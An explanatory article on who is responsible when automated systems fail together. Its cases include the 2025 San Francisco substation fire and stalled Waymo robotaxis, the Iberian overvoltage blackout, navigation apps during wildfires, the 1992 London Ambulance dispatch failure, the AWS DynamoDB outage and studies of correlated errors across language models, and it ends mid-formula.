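# Responsibility when many interacting autonomous systems fail together during a disaster

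## What does it mean for autonomous systems to fail together in a disaster?

Power grids, road traffic and emergency services now depend on machines that act without human instruction. Relays cut off damaged power lines, cars drive themselves, and software estimates when power will return. In a disaster, several of these systems can fail at the same time, and each can worsen the others' problems even while working exactly as its makers intended. Engineers, courts, regulators and philosophers have all studied who is then responsible, but they often mean different things by "responsible". Two blackouts in 2025 raised this question at very different scales. A blackout on 28 April took down the grid of mainland Spain and Portugal, and one on 20 December cut power to about a third of San Francisco and left driverless taxis stopped in intersections.

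### From a substation fire to a late ambulance

The San Francisco blackout began in a building at 8th and Mission Streets, where the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) houses a substation that feeds much of the city. At 1:04 pm an electric arc flashed inside a switchgear cabinet and started a fire. PG&E hired outside engineers at Exponent to investigate. Their report, *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026), finds that the surface of an insulating board behind a circuit breaker most likely broke down, probably with help from moisture and dirt. Protective relays, which detect a fault and trip circuit breakers to isolate it, cleared the first fault within 60 milliseconds. Seven breakers opened, as designed. About 14,000 customers lost power for a sustained period, and roughly 17,000 more lost it for seven seconds, until automatic switching re-energised their section.

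The blackout then grew about ninefold, and much of the growth was deliberate. According to IBEW 1245 (2026), the union local representing PG&E's electricians, a third of the station was offline when Dave Montoya, a substation electrician, arrived to take charge. Firefighters could not safely enter a building full of live equipment, so Montoya and the utility's control-room operators shut down the other two-thirds. The outage peaked around 4 pm, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*, and at its height some 130,000 customers had no electricity. PG&E (2025) reported reconnecting the last 3,800 of them at 4:31 on Tuesday morning, more than two and a half days after the fire.

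Traffic signals went dark across the affected districts, where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars operating. Waymo gave its own account of the day in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and a more detailed one in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger service (Waymo, 2026). A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases its software also sends a confirmation request to a remote assistant, and the car waits for the answer. The assistant is a person who can advise the car but does not steer it.

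Remote assistants usually answer the cars' requests promptly. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and by Waymo's account they had no notable trouble in the first hours. Some signals were out by noon, before the fire, and CBS News reported an earlier outage that began around 9:40 am. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests than usual. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, as The Voice of San Francisco reported from a later city hearing. They serve a national fleet that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) put at about 3,000 cars. Unanswered requests piled up, and some of the waiting cars stood still at intersections, adding to jams that the dark signals had already caused. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

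*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the effect on emergency crews. The 911 centre took 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. But between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers also had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. Those calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. An ambulance sent at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.

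At 5:32 pm firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, in Chinatown. The first unit arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline about the car and was still on hold at 5:53. By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had texted the company's co-chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on the same street. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reprinted the messages, which the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once, and the city received most of its reports about stalled cars between 6 and 8 pm.

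Published accounts disagree about how many cars stalled. KQED reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county's transport planners at SFCTA reported over 1,500 stalled vehicles, but both mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. Waymo reported in its filing that 829 vehicles operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of just under two per vehicle. The state commission defines these events as stops of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

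Even the correct figure measures obstruction poorly. According to Waymo, it includes cars that were only sitting in traffic, and more than 96 per cent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest needed someone at the scene. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesman told KQED that the company's own crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases, but the city's records show at least four such cases.

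One of the blocked crews was on its way to the substation itself. Firefighters got that call at 2:18 pm, and two minutes later the first unit found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it so that other engines could get in. The blackout stalled Waymo cars that day, but it may not have stalled this one. The city did not record why the car was there, and the queue of requests cannot explain it because the queue did not back up until about 5 pm. Nor has anyone shown that the delay prolonged the blackout, which would have completed a loop between the two failures. The 74 minutes between the arc flash and the dispatch of firefighters probably mattered a good deal more.

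The outage did feed back on itself in a simpler way, by slowing the people who had come to end it. Montoya told the union that he was already driving past dark signals and traffic jams on his way to the substation. The dispatchers' calls also cast doubt on Waymo's chronology. If the hotline was busy from about 3 pm, some cars were probably in difficulty well before the time Waymo gives for the start of the trouble.

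### Who controlled what

No single organisation could have managed the whole sequence, and none could see all of it.

| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Upkeep and switching of the substation; its warnings to the city; published restoration times | Traffic, or how driverless cars handled dark signals |
| Waymo | Where its cars drove, when they requested confirmation, how many people answered, when to suspend service | The power supply and the signals |
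| Remote assistants | The answer to each request | How many requests arrived, or how many colleagues were on shift |
| City agencies | 911 dispatch, firefighting, traffic officers, "avoid the area" messages to driverless fleets | Waymo's permits, software and staffing |
| State regulators | Permits, operating conditions and the data that operators must report | The response on the day |
| Mobile networks | The wireless link between cars and remote staff | The demand that a blackout puts on that link |

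The mobile networks' role is uncertain. The blackout knocked out some cellular service, and in the first days *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that several experts suspected lost connections had stranded the cars. Waymo later attributed the stalls to the surge in requests and did not mention lost connections. There is some reason to believe Waymo, because blaming the phone companies would have suited it better than admitting that its own staff fell behind.

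Forecasting software was another link. PG&E's chief executive, Sumeet Singh, told city supervisors in February that the company relies on algorithms to estimate restoration times and that they work from limited data. Local News Matters reported that the estimates PG&E sent out during the blackout were wrong. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to pull its cars off the street after it emerged, at about the time the stalls mounted, that those estimates had been far too optimistic. If Waymo had been planning around the estimates, PG&E's bad forecast helped keep Waymo's cars on the road. That is a plausible reading of the hearing, though nobody there said it directly.

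San Francisco experienced the cars' behavior most directly but had the least power over them, since the state holds most of the authority over Waymo. The city's dispatchers could send the company a message to avoid a street, and then follow up by phone.

### Autonomous systems, distribution shift and emergent failure

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts on the world without a human command at that moment. This definition is deliberately wide. It covers the relay at the substation, which follows a rule an engineer wrote, and the Waymo car, much of whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It also covers AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves. The cabinet that caught fire contained a small autonomous system too, a heater meant to keep the equipment dry and wired to switch on only when both of the cabinet's breakers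 were open. One breaker was closed that afternoon, so the heater was probably off, as designed, and Exponent thinks this made condensation inside the cabinet more likely.

Much of the best evidence about joint failures comes from fixed controls of this kind, especially on power grids, because their failures are easier to reconstruct. In San Francisco, relay recordings let Exponent reconstruct the first fault to within half a cycle of the alternating current, less than a hundredth of a second. Waymo told the state commission that, without an expert's manual review of each stoppage, one cannot always be certain whether the car had needed the help it received. Lessons from relays still apply to learned systems, because a queue or an overload does not depend on how a machine got its rules. However, a learned system may respond to an unfamiliar scene in a way that nobody specified.

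A distribution shift is a change that puts a system in conditions unlike those it was designed, trained or tested for. The term comes from statistics, where the "distribution" is the pattern of cases from which the training data came. On 20 December, there was hardly a shift for any one Waymo car, because a dark traffic signal is a routine event and the software had a procedure for it. But more signals than usual were dark at once, which increased the load on the staff answering the cars' confirmation requests. Waymo said that it had introduced these requests out of caution in its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. The shift affected the cars and staff as a whole, so a test of one car at one dark intersection would have missed it.

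Calling an event a distribution shift does not settle whether anyone should have foreseen it. Waymo described the day as "a novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, disagreed, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

An emergent failure is one that the interaction of several systems produces and that none of them would have produced alone. The test is to remove the contributing conditions one at a time, and the evening's mass stalling meets it. Without the blackout, the cars would have stopped at red lights and gone on green. Without the confirmation step, they would have crept through dark intersections much as human drivers do. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued to the Chronicle that the jams would have cleared if the cars had been free to go ahead. With enough assistants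 on shift, the queue would never have formed.

The gridlock as a whole does not qualify. Waymo holds that the dark signals were its main cause, and SFMTA, which had good reason to argue otherwise, conceded that the effects of the outage and of the stranded cars are hard to tell apart. The fire does not qualify either, since worn insulation in a damp building can fail without a taxi company's involvement. The afternoon therefore included an ordinary equipment failure, a deliberate shutdown and an emergent failure, and an answer about responsibility for one of them may not apply to the other two.

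### Four meanings of "responsible"

PG&E and Waymo both accepted responsibility in public. Singh told the supervisors, "We take responsibility for the outage last December" (Barnard, 2026, *SF supervisors grill PG&E officials about mass outage last December, demanding accountability*). At a hearing in March, Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, said that the company "takes full responsibility for the communication gaps that occurred that evening". A listener can't tell from either statement who caused what, whether anyone did wrong, or who will pay. The word "responsibility" covers four separate questions, and they have different answers in the San Francisco case.

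Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one did anything wrong. Montoya contributed directly to the blackout by helping to switch off two-thirds of a substation, but it would be absurd to blame him for it. The relays also contributed, by disconnecting 14,000 customers to contain a fault. The ambulance's delay had more contributors, including the failed insulation, the congestion, the car in the ambulance's path and the unanswered hotline. An inquiry starts with a list of contributors like this one, but the list does not rank them.

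Fault means falling short of the conduct that the law or a reasonable standard required. The most damaging evidence against PG&E is that, in the month before the fire, its crews replaced a damaged breaker in the same cabinet but, according to SFist's (2026) summary of the investigation, left in place a warped insulating board with burned spots. Exponent did not call this fault, and had not been asked to. It was looking for the "direct cause", which PG&E defines as the immediate cause of an event, whose removal would have prevented it. The "root cause", which PG&E looks for at the lowest level of management that could have acted, was left for a separate study. The Waymo cars that waited for an answer were following their instructions, so any fault must lie in the decision to make them wait or in the number of people there to reply.

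Liability is a legal obligation to pay for harm, and it may or may not require fault. PG&E began paying long before anyone had established why the board failed. PG&E (2026) reported automatic credits of $200 to each residential customer and $2,500 to each business, and about 2,600 further claims by 26 January. It had refused about 4 per cent of those claims, mostly because the loss had no connection with the substation. PG&E chose to make these payments, and a court might still order more; small businesses have filed a class action against the utility. The payments were also tied to electricity accounts. A household could claim for spoiled food, but a credit on a power bill does not remedy the harm to the patient who waited 40 extra minutes for an ambulance. Whether PG&E, Waymo or neither owes that patient anything is a separate legal question.

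The last meaning is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. A party can have this duty without being at fault if it is the only one that holds the data or can change the machine. Waymo was slow to meet this duty. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reported that in January the company declined to tell the state commission how many vehicles had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later it voluntarily published the number of stoppages. In March it still would not tell supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

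Waymo was more forthcoming about repairs. It added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Its director of product management explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to consult remote staff at dark signals. Yet the filing that listed these changes also told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address. Waymo was willing to explain and make repairs, but it conceded no fault. The repairs were also specific to blackouts. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California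 freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the state ordered the company off California's freeways in November after trouble in construction zones.

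## How do systems that each follow their design bring each other down?

Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco because a cautious rule, harmless in any one car, sent requests for help from hundreds of cars to the same small staff. Solar farms, navigation apps, an ambulance dispatch system and the software behind Amazon's data centres have also failed, in other ways. Most of the machines involved worked as they were set to, though in Spain some of the settings were wrong.

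### Power plants that disconnected to protect themselves

The grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes the collapse as Europe's first overvoltage blackout.

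Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Manufacturers build equipment for a limited range of voltage, and too much can damage insulation and components. On a high-voltage grid, the voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which is the flow of energy into the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines and back out again in every cycle of the alternating current. This flow does no useful work. Engineers measure it in MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive), and they measure active power, the kind that lights a lamp, in megawatts (MW). A device that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and one that absorbs reactive power lowers it.

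Transmission lines both supply and absorb reactive power. An energised line always supplies some, and it absorbs more as its current rises, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. Sunny days make this more likely because local solar panels meet demand and leave less power for the transmission lines to carry, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a review by the British research centre UKERC.

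In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, but this also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest by hand.

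Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so each plant's reactive power stayed proportional to its active power. A plant absorbing at a power factor of 0.98 takes in about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it delivers. From that ratio, Albustami and Taha calculated in *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) that the reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The voltage rose while the grid needed more absorption.

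At 12:32:57 a relay responded to overvoltage by disconnecting a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 MW of wind and solar generation. Those plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. Losing them removed more absorption at once than the grid had lost during the whole preceding ramp, and the voltage at other plants rose again. Solar plants near Badajoz generating 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW of wind and solar generation in five provinces followed at 12:33:17. This was a cascade, in which each failure changes conditions in a way that triggers the next.

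By 12:33:19 the peninsula's alternating current was falling out of step with the rest of Europe's. All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21, which was 24 seconds after the Granada trip. A direct-current link to France lasted three seconds longer.

When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV. An overvoltage relay can trip even when the grid voltage is in range, because it often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer. Albustami and Taha explain that a transformer adjusted for a lower grid voltage will deliver too high a voltage to the plant once the grid voltage rises, and readjustment usually takes at least half a minute. Operators watching the transmission grid don't see the voltage on the plant's side.

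Spain's grid rules had also left little room for error. They allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, whereas Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which a plant could disconnect was therefore 5 kV at most, and zero for some plants. Many owners had not kept even to those limits. The panel found relays set to trip below the required voltages, and some that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. These relays worked as they were set to, even though their settings violated the grid's rules.

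The renewable plants could have helped control the voltage. Modern inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and many wind turbines to the grid, can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises, and respond in a fraction of a second. Spanish rules did not require renewable plants to do this, so nobody had set them up for it. According to UKERC, the Spanish grid operator had spotted the gap and was waiting for its regulator to approve a new rule. Conventional power stations had to control voltage, but several met their target less than 75 per cent of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly these stations had to respond, and the stations faced no financial penalty for falling short.

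Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers in an emergency, worked as planned but didn't stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, in which the grid's frequency falls and cutting demand restores the balance. In this case overvoltage had caused the shortage, and cutting off customers left the lines even more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have prevented the collapse either, because the peninsula still lost synchronism when the panel simulated the event with much higher inertia.

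The panel drew its findings as a root-cause tree. Several branches lead to the fast rise in voltage and then to the cascade, including the fixed power factors, the weak response of conventional plants, the manual reactors, the lightly loaded lines and the narrow margin. Small solar installations, many of them on rooftops, have their own branch because some tripped as the voltage rose and neither the transmission operator nor the local network operators could see most of them.

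The machines in the cascade applied fixed thresholds and constant ratios, and people operated the reactor switches, so AI did not cause the blackout. Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, told reporters that the problem was voltage control and that "it's something we've been able to do for decades", as quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* (2026).

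The panel judged manual control too slow to stop the cascade in the last 38 seconds, once the voltage had begun its final climb. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) examines whether fast automatic control could do better. In a simulation of a standard 39-node test grid, a large customer suddenly disconnects and pushes one plant's voltage over its relay's threshold. The relay waits 0.16 seconds and then trips the plant, and nine more plants follow. If plants together absorb an extra 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage falls and the relay resets with 28 milliseconds to spare. Across 108 such events on four simulated grids, 1,363 trips occurred without the extra absorption and none with it.

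Those results assume that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops below the threshold. Many reset only after it falls a little further, and a gap of just 2 per cent can greatly change how much absorption the grid must hold in reserve. Albustami and colleagues also found that when relays are set to trip faster than the quickest control can act, some plants disconnect however large the reserve is. An owner who chooses a very fast relay protects the plant's equipment but leaves others no time to keep the plant connected. The problem extends beyond solar farms and beyond Spain. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres disconnected in a similar way after a fault.

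### Eight hundred cars and one helpdesk

The Spanish plants tripped in sequence, but driverless cars that depend on the same remote staff can all get stuck without affecting each other directly, because a shortage of staff affects every car at once. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a fallback.

Suppose a company has 800 driverless cars and a remote staff of 60. Each request for help takes three minutes, so the staff can handle 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each car needs help once every four hours, so the fleet sends 200 requests an hour. About ten staff are busy at any moment, and a manager looking for savings might well think the team is too large.

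Now a blackout shuts off the traffic signals, and each car needs help after every 20 minutes of driving and stands still until someone answers. If the cars' first requests are spread evenly over the first 20 minutes, 40 arrive every minute and the staff answer 20, so the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, every car has requested help once and 400 cars are standing still.

At that point the queue stops growing. The only cars still moving are those the staff have already released, and each sends another request 20 minutes after its release. New requests therefore arrive at 20 a minute, as fast as the staff can clear them. Each car now alternates between waiting for 20 minutes and driving for 20, so half the fleet is blocking the road at any time, even with the staff working at full capacity.

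In general, once the staff are fully busy:

cars moving = requests cleared per minute × minutes of driving between requests

Here that is 20 × 20 = 400. The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so if the company had put 1,000 cars on the road, 400 would still be moving and 600 would be stopped.

The formula also shows why a small outage is a poor test. If each car needed help after every 40 minutes of driving, the staff could barely keep all 800 moving. If the cars needed help every 30 minutes, 200 would be stopped, and if they needed it every ten minutes, 600 would be. A company could go through several minor blackouts without a serious queue and wrongly conclude that its system copes with blackouts. To keep the whole fleet moving in the example, it would need 120 staff, about 110 of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day. Letting the cars handle dark signals alone would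 be far cheaper, provided they can do so safely.

These numbers are an example, not an estimate of what happened to Waymo, and a real queue could easily be worse. The example assumes that a car drives off as soon as it gets its answer, but Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He had also seen poor systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many to handle, and he speculated that this might help explain Waymo's jams. He wrote that such a system could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

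### Empty roads beside a wildfire

Navigation apps treat empty streets as fast ones, which is usually correct. On 6 December 2017 the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405 at the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. Some nearby streets were empty because their residents had fled, and apps sent some drivers who were trying to avoid the closure into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that the Los Angeles police then warned drivers against using the apps near the fire.

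One of the misdirected drivers was a journalist on the way to cover the fires. According to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), the navigation app Waze suggested the back streets of Bel Air as a route to the Getty Center museum. A police officer stood at the turn to keep drivers out, but the app showed neither the closure nor the fire.

This was an awkward kind of distribution shift, because the software's estimate may well have been accurate. The streets were clear of traffic, but for a different reason than usual, and traffic speeds don't show why a street is clear. The better the evacuation went, the higher the software would have ranked the evacuated streets.

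The city knew which areas it had evacuated, but KPCC reported that nobody had sent the boundaries to the app companies. Road closures went to Waze only after several rounds of checks that began with officers in the field. The checks were useful because a false closure also misdirects traffic. Waze told USA Today that it normally marked such areas as off limits within an hour or two, which is a long time near a wind-driven fire. By Thursday it had marked about 150 closed road segments according to Carrier Management (2017), or about 110 according to USA Today.

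The apps could hinder an evacuation as well as endanger their own users. Los Angeles councilman Paul Koretz complained in a motion that they had caused congestion where officials were trying to close streets, MyNewsLA reported. Routing software can correct itself in a way the Spanish grid could not, because it stops sending drivers to a street once traffic there slows, but near a fire that correction comes only after the cars have arrived.

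The 2017 gap in data exchange had been partly filled by January 2025, when much larger fires hit Los Angeles. Waze reports that it supplied closure information for about 5,000 road segments, affecting 177,500 drives, and that it worked with the state's emergency office and the provider of the Zonehaven evacuation maps. These figures don't show whether anyone reached safety sooner. The evacuation from the Palisades Fire also had two problems that better routing could not have solved.

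One problem during the Palisades Fire was the road layout. Residents on both sides of Sunset Boulevard had to converge on it to leave, and fire blocked the coast road to the west. The University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* reports traffic data showing that cars in Temescal Canyon slowed to 9 miles an hour two hours after the first report of smoke, and later to 6. At 3:15 pm, traffic on part of Sunset Boulevard stopped altogether. The other problem was that officials ordered the evacuation late, according to an Associated Press investigation published by PBS, *Homes were burning and roads jammed before evacuation order for Palisades Fire*. Even an app that relayed every official order immediately would have alerted residents late.

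### Ambulances that the computer had lost

The London Ambulance Service switched fully to a new computer dispatch system at 7 am on Monday 26 October 1992. At the peak later that day, callers waited an average of about ten minutes for someone to pick up the phone. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traced the breakdown to several loops that reinforced one another.

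The software chose which ambulance to send, so it needed each one's location and availability. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Reports went missing in radio black spots or when too many crews transmitted at once. Some crews pressed the buttons in the wrong order or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. These problems were not new, but until that Monday controllers had kept paper copies and corrected the computer's records as they went. Under the new arrangement, staff worked without paper, sat in unfamiliar positions and had to rely on the computer's choices alone.

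Early in the morning there were few calls and the staff coped. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more and more vehicles. It sent two ambulances to the same patient, or sent one from far away when another was closer. That left fewer ambulances for the next patient, so the computer had to search farther away and took longer to find one.

Each mismatch also produced an "exception message" for staff to resolve, and unresolved messages generated further messages. The growing list slowed the computer, and older entries scrolled off the screen, where staff could easily miss them. At one point staff cleared the whole list to speed up the system. The inquiry thought this probably increased the number of emergencies with no ambulance on the way.

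Patients who were still waiting called again, which tied up the call-takers and delayed new callers. Crews grew frustrated because they arrived late and faced angry members of the public. The inquiry suspected that frustrated crews pressed the buttons less reliably, which would have made the computer's information even worse.

The dispatch system itself produced most of the extra demand on the two days. Managers said the days had been unusually busy, but the inquiry found that the service carried fewer patients on each day than its October average, and that calls were only 6 per cent above average after it adjusted for repeats.

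The inquiry concluded that on those two days "the system did what it had been designed to do", but that the design had fatal flaws. Managers had launched it with 81 known problems unresolved, including two in the service's category for severe degradation. The service went back to a partly manual method on the afternoon of 27 October.

The computer did crash outright at about 2 am on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks the memory ran out. The backup failed to take over. Staff went back to paper and there was little disruption, partly because few people call at that hour. The crash also made it obvious that staff should stop relying on the computer, whereas on 26 October it had kept offering plausible choices and controllers had no easy way to tell which were wrong.

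London Ambulance Service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), written after a later failure, lists IT problems, terrorist attacks and the Olympic Games among the events the service's contingency plans now cover.

### Two programs that overtook each other

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power that many organisations depend on. Late on 19 October 2025, part of its Northern Virginia operation failed, and the trouble lasted more than 14 hours. The sequence of events is known from AWS's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

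The failure began with DNS, the directory that translates a service's name into network addresses. AWS automatically updates the entries for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services need. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, each take the latest plan and write it into the directory. The copies work independently in separate locations so that the directory stays current even if one copy fails.

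Before an Enactor starts writing, it checks once that its plan is newer than the one in place. That night, one Enactor passed the check and then ran unusually slowly. While it worked, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor wrote one of them into the whole directory. The slow Enactor then reached the main entry for DynamoDB and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start but was now out of date.

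After finishing a plan, an Enactor deletes plans that are much older. When the faster Enactor did this, it also deleted the old plan that had just gone live, which left the directory entry for DynamoDB empty at 11:48 pm. The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on which process acts first. AWS described it as a hidden defect, so the design itself was flawed. Each Enactor followed its instructions, but the defect could cause a failure only when at least two Enactors were running, and AWS had added the extra copies for reliability.

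Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 am, but most of the outage came after that repair, and AWS did not declare the event over until 2:20 pm. The physical servers that customers rent space on must regularly renew a registration, which AWS calls a lease, with a management system. Renewal required DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. The system was busy but made no progress, whereas the helpdesk in the invented fleet clears 20 requests a minute even at its worst. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and the leases were back by 5:28 am.

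New servers then began to start faster than their network settings could reach them. An automatic health check tested some of these servers too early, recorded them as faulty and removed them from service, then restored them when the next test succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the checking system, which set off a further safeguard that took more working capacity offline. The connection errors ended after engineers switched off that safeguard at 9:36 am. As in Spain, a protective mechanism had removed equipment the service needed.

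The support desk failed in the same way. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. The checking system instead returned wrong results and locked legitimate customers out for nearly three hours. Afterwards, AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also said it would limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove.

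### Who could have stopped them

In all five cases, machines acted on a condition that other machines or people were changing at the same time, and their rules did not account for the change. A relay disconnects its plant based on the voltage there, regardless of the effect on the plant next door. A waiting car does not respond to the length of the queue, and an Enactor did not recheck the age of its plan. As with Waymo's cars, testing each machine separately would probably have revealed little.

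The Spanish voltages, the London messages and the AWS leases got worse because of their own effects, but other failures levelled off. The invented queue, though bad, settles at 400 cars, and a street full of misdirected drivers stops attracting more. This difference affects how much time there is to respond and who responds.

| Case | Who could have prevented it | Who could have stopped it once it began |
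|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | The regulator, the grid operator and the plant owners, through voltage rules, automatic reactors and relay settings | Nobody acting by hand; only fast automatic controls |
| Invented car fleet | The company, with more staff or fewer requests | The company, by letting cars proceed or taking them off the road |
| Wildfire routing | The city and the app companies, by sharing evacuation boundaries | Police at the roadside, one driver at a time; the apps, once they had the closures |
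| London ambulances | The service's managers, by delaying the launch | The same managers, by going back to paper |
| AWS outage | Amazon, by correcting the race condition | Amazon's engineers, by hand |

When one organisation was in charge, somebody had both the authority and the time to act, though recovery could still be slow. Amazon owned every part of its system and still needed more than half a day to recover, and London's managers took until the second afternoon to abandon a method that was clearly failing. In the wildfire case, the city knew where the danger was, but the app companies controlled the directions. In Spain, several parties had made or put off the important decisions long before the Granada transformer tripped.

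## What do experiments with AI agents show about failures of the whole group?

A real disaster happens once, so investigators can only infer what would have happened without one of the machines. Researchers can run that comparison with AI agents by testing a model alone and in a group of copies, changing one condition at a time and counting the failures. Most of this work uses large language models, which are programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software.

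### Different vendors, the same mistakes

An ambulance service that distrusts its AI model might buy a second one from another company and act only when the two agree. This helps only if the models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed, so the errors of the two best products may be less independent than those of two mediocre ones.

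Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how much a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

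independent votes = models ÷ (1 + (models − 1) × average correlation)

For nine models the result is about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of the sentences are debatable, though, so a model counted as wrong sometimes only disagreed with most people.

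An average over pairs can still hide how often all the models fail at once, which matters most in a backup. Suppose three models each fail on two of four emergency calls, and each pair of models has exactly one failure in common. Two different patterns fit those figures. In one, all three models fail on the first call and each fails alone on one of the others, so one call in four has no working model. In the other, no model fails on the first call and a different pair fails on each of the rest, so every call has at least one working model.

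In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3 per cent. Because the observed rate is based on just 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

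Mixing suppliers does reduce the correlation, but that may not reduce shared mistakes by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If *p* and *q* are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then:

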